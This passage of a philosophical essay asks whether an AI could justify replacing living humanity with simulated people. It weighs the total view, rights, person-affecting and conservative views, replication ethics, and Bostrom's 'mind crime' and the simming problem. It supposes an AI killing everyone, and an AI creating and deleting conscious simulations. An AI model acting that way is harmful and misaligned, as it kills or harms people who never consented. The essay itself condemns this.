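If $p$ is 20%, forty billion simulated people are enough for the total view to favour replacement. If $p$ is one in a million, it takes eight quadrillion. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least $10^{58}$ digital people. With that many, the total view would favour replacement even if $p$ were $10^{-48}$, when it is almost certain that the simulated people are not conscious.

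But the formula applies only if the AI has to choose between living people and all $N$ simulated ones. If it can run most of the simulations while keeping people alive, $N$ should include only the extra people it could simulate with the resources that living people use. On the rough figures given earlier, the sunlight needed to grow one person's food could supply 2 kilowatts of electricity, or 16 terawatts for eight billion people.

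| Power for each simulated person | Extra people the AI could run | Replacement wins if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt (emulating firing neurons) | 16 million | never |
| 1 kilowatt (Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a brain's abilities) | 16 billion | $p$ is above 50% |
| 1 watt (a million times less than emulation needs now) | 16 trillion | $p$ is above 0.05% |

The answer therefore depends more on engineering than on philosophy, at least for an AI confined to Earth.

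The formula also ignores the risk that no conscious people will be left. If ordinary computers can't be conscious, none of the simulated people are. Suppose $p$ is 20% and the AI replaces everyone with 50 billion simulated people. The expected number of conscious people is 10 billion, more than the 8 billion alive now, but there is an 80% chance that there are none. Someone who wanted to avoid that result could give less weight to each additional life. If the value of an outcome rose with the square root of the number of conscious people, the AI would need 200 billion simulated people to break even, instead of 40 billion.

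If each simulated life is worth $w$ times a living one, the left side of the formula becomes $pwN$. Shulman and Bostrom's happier minds would make $w$ large. But if a fault in the simulation made lives slightly worse than not living at all, $w$ would be negative, and a larger $N$ would make things worse. An AI that ran the same faulty program billions of times would repeat the fault in every life.

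### People who haven't agreed

The sum leaves out the fact that the AI kills people who want to live. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy man and transplanting his organs. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon should do it, even though more people would live. Those who believe in rights explain that the man's body and life are his, so other people's gains can't justify taking them. The AI has a weaker excuse than the surgeon, because the five patients will die if he does nothing, whereas nobody will suffer if the AI never creates its simulated people.

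Some rights theorists allow that a large enough benefit can override a right, such as when killing one person would save a million. They could still reject the AI's plan by insisting that the benefit must come from rescuing people rather than creating them. Consent would remove their objection, but the AI would need it from each person it let die. As Williams's two stories suggest, people's answers might depend heavily on how the AI described the plan.

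People who hold person-affecting views reject the sum for a different reason. For the philosopher Jan Narveson, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If the AI kills Ines, she is worse off, but if it leaves her alone, no simulated person is worse off, because that person never exists. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people whose existence depends on what we do, and they expect most people to reject it for that reason. A milder version might give existing people extra weight. If each counted a thousand times as much as a possible person, replacement would come out ahead only if $pN$ exceeded eight trillion, which it still would for a large enough $N$.

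It might seem enough to say that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses an objection to this idea from John Broome, who calls such neutrality greedy. A version of his argument applies to Ines and Marta. The numbers show how good the rest of each woman's life would be:

| World | Ines | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | never exists |
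| B | 10 | 3 |
| C | 0 (the AI lets her die) | 20 |

If adding Marta is neutral, B is no worse than A. C has the same two people as B and more well-being, so anyone who adds up well-being will call C better than B. But then C can't be worse than A, because that would make B worse than A too. The supposedly neutral addition of Marta has therefore offset the harm to Ines. Someone who thinks C is worse than A could deny that Marta's gain outweighs Ines's death, but that means caring about how the AI treats Ines as well as how much well-being the world contains.

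### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thinks someone who would happily swap a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso treats the Tintoretto as a container for a certain amount of value instead of cherishing it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, he gives three grounds for the bias. A thing can matter as the particular thing it is, it can matter to someone because of their relationship with it, and we should accept some things as they come instead of reshaping them.

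All three apply to Ines. She is a particular woman, not a quantity of well-being. Her sister loves her and wouldn't accept a better sister in her place. There is also some reason to accept people as they are. But Cohen's bias isn't absolute, and he doesn't say how much more value it would take to outweigh it, so it can't show that the AI should refuse every exchange.

The bias would also protect simulated people once they existed. An AI that adopted it wouldn't replace Ines with a happier program, and if such a program already existed, the AI wouldn't replace it with next year's version either. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to outdated digital minds being erased and replaced by newer ones on the same hardware, so huge numbers of them might live very briefly.

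Others have tried to explain the same intuitions without Cohen's bias. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) observes that someone who judges actions only by their results can explain many such cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. On this view, the living Ines's twenty years of teaching add to her value, and a program started this morning has no such history. But if history only adds to a total, enough simulated people could outweigh it.

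*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) starts from the fact that people become attached to things in their lives and that breaking these attachments is painful. This explains why the AI shouldn't take Ines from her sister, but it does less to explain what is wrong with killing both of them painlessly at the same moment, since neither would grieve and their copies would still have each other. Cohen's view explains this case better, because a valuable thing can be lost even if nobody is left to miss it.

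### Whether humanity would survive

Many people would mourn the end of humanity as well as the deaths of individuals. Frick contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake, as many people think a species or a great work of art is. This second reason doesn't lead to the sum above. For example, someone who values blue whales wants the species to survive but doesn't want as many whales as possible.

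It also does little to protect Ines, since humanity could survive without her and almost everyone else. Shiller makes a similar point when he allows that we might keep a few small human communities for the sake of diversity, because the value of preserving a species hardly depends on how many members it has.

Whether humanity could survive as a simulation depends on what humanity is. Frick leaves this question open. *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people, when pressed, treat humanity as something like a corporate entity, independent of its parts, rather than simply as all the humans now alive. A university can outlast all its students and move to new buildings, so perhaps humanity could move to a computer. A simulation that started from scans of everyone would be a fairly good candidate, because it would inherit their languages, friendships and unfinished arguments. But to explore many possibilities,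 the AI might start a thousand such simulations under different laws. The inhabitants of different simulations would never meet, and it is unclear which of the simulations, if any, would be humanity.

Torres sorts views about extinction by asking what is bad about it. Going extinct is a process in which people may suffer and die early, while being extinct is the resulting condition of there being no more people. On equivalence views, which Torres largely accepts, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On further-loss views, the absence of people is also bad because it means the loss of future happiness, art or science. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of people would be better than their continued existence, though nearly all oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

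Torres also notes that Bostrom and others define humanity broadly enough to include artificial successors, so two people who agree that we should prevent human extinction may want very different futures. In Torres's main discussion of further losses, the AI that replaces us has no moral value of its own. If conscious simulated people take our place instead, the views seem to imply the following:

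| View | The AI kills everyone | Everyone freely chooses to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the deaths | Not bad |
| Further loss, counting simulated people as humanity | Very bad, because of the deaths | Little or no loss |
| Further loss, counting only biological humans | Very bad, because of the deaths and because humanity is gone | Bad, because humanity is gone |
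| Pro-extinctionist, because life contains too much suffering | Very bad, and the suffering continues in the simulations | No improvement if simulated people suffer as we do |

Every row condemns the killing. The views come apart only when people die out by choice, which is the case Shiller defends.

### Running the same life again

The total view has another odd result if the AI runs the same simulation more than once. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines several people dying of a disease that has spared their brains, with just enough time left to scan them. Each would live an equally good life as an emulation, sealed off from the rest of the world. A programmer can run $N$ different people once each, or run one of them, Alice, $N$ times, with exactly the same experiences every time and no knowledge of the other runs.

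If each life has value $V$ and values add up, both choices are worth $NV$. Scanning one brain takes less work than scanning $N$, so the programmer should choose Alice. Kent finds it hard to believe that a universe with a billion identical Alices is as good as one with a billion different people. He distinguishes replication inferiority, the view that repeating Alice's life is worth less than running somebody else's, from replication futility, the view that repeating it is worth nothing. Under replication inferiority, if each repetition were worth half as much as the one before, for instance, a billion Alices would together be worth slightly less than $2V$.

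One argument for futility is that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter. It also isn't clear how to count them. If someone split every wire lengthwise in a computer simulating a person named Alice, it would be unclear whether the computer was running her once or twice.

Bostrom argued against this kind of view in a 2006 paper on duplicated brains. If the universe is so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere, and repeated experiences don't count, then no one can increase or reduce the suffering in the world. Futility also seems much less plausible for bad lives. If the AI runs a life of constant agony and then runs it again, few people would say the second run does no harm.

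Kent argues that if identical lives add little value, nearly identical lives must also add little. If one Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, her life can't be worth much more than an exact repetition would be. He imagines an AI whose task is to create as many valuable human lives as it can. If its designers tell it only that identical lives don't count separately, it will repeat whichever life is easiest to simulate, with trivial changes each time. They would also have to tell it how different two lives must be before both count in full.

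Any such rule could also apply to living people. If it describes a life by 33 yes-or-no facts, there are about 8.6 billion kinds of life ($2^{33}$), so a population only slightly larger than today's would have to contain duplicates. Kent warns against using arguments like these to devalue groups of people who seem alike. He thinks any sensible measure would treat all people now alive as completely different from one another, but he doesn't have such a measure.

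An AI studying possibilities would learn nothing from repeating a life exactly. But if it ran Ines's life many times with tiny variations to see how often she finished her novel, many of those lives might stay similar for years. Suppose it starts with 1,000 scans and runs fifty million nearly identical lives from each. On the total view, these count as fifty billion people, more than enough to replace everyone alive if $p$ is 20%. Under replication futility, they are worth hardly more than 1,000 lives.

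An AI that explored widely would do better by this standard, because its simulated people would differ more. But valuing variety doesn't make every new kind of life worth creating, since possible human lives include ones spent in famines that never happened and in forms of slavery that nobody has invented.

### The simming problem

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described the "simming problem" in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). In his novels, vastly intelligent machines called Minds often run simulations before making decisions that affect whole societies. For most purposes, they can predict public opinion with equations that don't represent anyone in particular. Sometimes, though, they can get a useful answer only by modelling individuals in so much detail that the individuals think for themselves. Switching off the simulation would then amount to genocide, so the Minds sometimes use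 a method they privately call Just Guessing, which combines history and analysis.

Bostrom called a similar danger "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that wanted to understand human psychology might create trillions of conscious simulations, expose them to various situations, and destroy them when it had nothing more to learn, possibly without anyone outside the computer noticing. Mogensen raises a related worry in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, that humans' treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds we see mainly as tools. A curious AI would probably also see simulated people mainly as tools.

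This creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes that simulations could take the place of people:

1. A simulation either contains people or it doesn't.
2. If it does, the AI can harm them, and ending the simulation may kill them.
3. If it doesn't, it preserves nobody.

A simulation's level of detail may not determine whether it contains people, though the dilemma is sometimes put as if a faithful simulation must and a crude one can't. If Searle or the supporters of integrated information theory are right, the AI could run an extremely accurate emulation of Ines on an ordinary computer without the emulation being conscious. The AI could then study human possibilities without harming anybody, but it wouldn't have preserved anybody.

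A crude model of Ines might be too simple to be a person but still able to suffer, as a mouse presumably can. The AI would then be hurting something without preserving anyone. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, as a safeguard, a test that would approve a program only if it was certainly not a person. The test could reject some harmless programs, as long as it never approved a person. Nobody has such a test, and it might still approve a program that could suffer but wasn't a person.

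The AI will probably be unsure which of its simulations contain people. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the simulated people are conscious, then replacing humanity with them has an 80% chance of leaving nobody, and deleting a billion of them has a 20% chance of killing a billion people. It can't assume that they are conscious when it claims to have preserved humanity and then assume that they aren't when it wants the computer for something else.

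The best reply to the dilemma is that being able to harm people, as parents can harm their children, doesn't mean harming them. The AI could simulate only lives that are likely to go well, and never end a simulation while anyone in it wanted to live. That might be a decent way to treat simulated people, but it would greatly limit what the AI could learn. It couldn't find out how Marta's town would cope with a plague, or what would happen under a law that it expected to make people miserable. It might also misjudge which laws would make people miserable, since it runs simulations to find that out.

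The AI's obligations would also build up. If it started a thousand towns a year, each with 5,000 people, and never switched any off, after a century it would have begun 500 million lives, not counting children born in the towns. If none of those people aged and each needed a kilowatt, they would use 500 gigawatts. Each new experiment would leave less energy for the next, so eventually the AI would have to stop exploring or start ending lives.

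The AI might try to avoid deleting simulated people by pausing and storing them. A pause does no obvious harm to people who never notice it, and the AI could restart them whenever it had energy to spare. But if it never restarts them, they lose the rest of their lives, just as they would if it had deleted them.
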